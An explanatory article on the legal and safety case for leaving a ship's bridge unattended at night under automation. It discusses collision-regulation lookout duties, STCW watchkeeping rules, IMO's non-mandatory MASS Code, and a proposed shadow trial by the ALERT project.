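An unattended engine room's most important protection may be the officer on the bridge, who is awake and receives the important engine alarms. That officer can telephone another engineer, warn nearby ships or steer away from the coast while the ship still has speed. If the bridge is empty too, nobody is there to hear the alarm. The good record of unattended engine rooms comes from ships that had someone on watch, so it does not show that a ship is safe when everyone is asleep. Lehtovaara and Tervo's rule that a serious engine alarm should also call the officer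 back to the bridge would help, but the officer would still have to wake up and get there before responding.

An unattended bridge would be easier to justify if an engineer were awake and on duty while the officer slept. The engineer might not be able to navigate, but could answer the alarm, go to the officer's cabin and make sure the officer got up.

### The duty to keep a lookout

Rule 5 of the international collision regulations requires every vessel to "at all times maintain a proper look-out by sight and hearing", and by all other appropriate means, so as to make a full appraisal of the situation and the risk of collision. The rule does not specify where the lookout has to stand, or that it must be a person, so supporters of an empty bridge can argue that cameras and microphones provide sight and hearing. It is harder to argue that they provide a full appraisal, because if the software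 has not recognized a boat, nobody on the ship has assessed the risk of hitting it. Rule 2 also does not excuse a captain who neglects any precaution required by the ordinary practice of seamen, and going to bed with nobody on watch is far from ordinary practice.

STCW is less ambiguous, because it forbids the officer on watch to leave the bridge area until properly relieved. The officer may keep the lookout alone in daylight if conditions are good, but must have a second person at night. In the 1990s, several countries ran trials in which the officer kept the lookout alone after dark, and IMO ended them later that decade. Leaving the bridge empty at night would go well beyond those trials.

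Under the convention, a flag state (the country where a ship is registered) may authorize a trial of automated systems for a limited period if it is satisfied that the ship will be at least as safe. It must inform IMO at least six months in advance, and other countries can keep the trial out of their waters by objecting. A mid-ocean trial would be the easiest to arrange because there is no coastal state to object. But these provisions cover watchkeeping and do not suspend the duty to keep a lookout under the collision regulations.

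### What the new code changes

IMO's *MASS Code* does not remove these obstacles because it is non-mandatory. A flag state can use it to assess a design but not to override a binding convention. Under a timetable IMO agreed in 2025, a mandatory version would follow by July 2030 and take effect in January 2032.

The code requires that crew "always be able and prepared to take over", but with "ample time" to understand the situation, and it is unclear how this applies to someone who is on board but not on watch. It could be read as ruling out sleep, since nobody can take over while asleep, but it could also be read as allowing an officer to sleep if they have 20 minutes' warning and a tested alarm. The same ambiguity appears in IMO's earlier review of its conventions, completed in 2021, which described ships whose automation sometimes runs unsupervised "with seafarers on board ready to take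 control".

The rule for engineers requires them to be on call, which everyone understands to allow sleep. If IMO used the same words for the bridge, it would settle whether the officer there may sleep. IMO would also need to specify how quickly the officer must respond and what the ship does in the meantime, because the engine room rules can leave more of that to the machinery and the officer on watch.

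No flag state appears to have approved an ocean crossing on which everyone responsible for the bridge may sleep. The ALERT project's partners hope to get approval for a sea trial, but they could collect much of the evidence before then. One officer would keep the normal watch while the software ran alongside and woke a second officer whenever it would have needed help. The researchers could then time the second officer's response and compare the two officers' decisions, and the ship would still comply with every existing rule.
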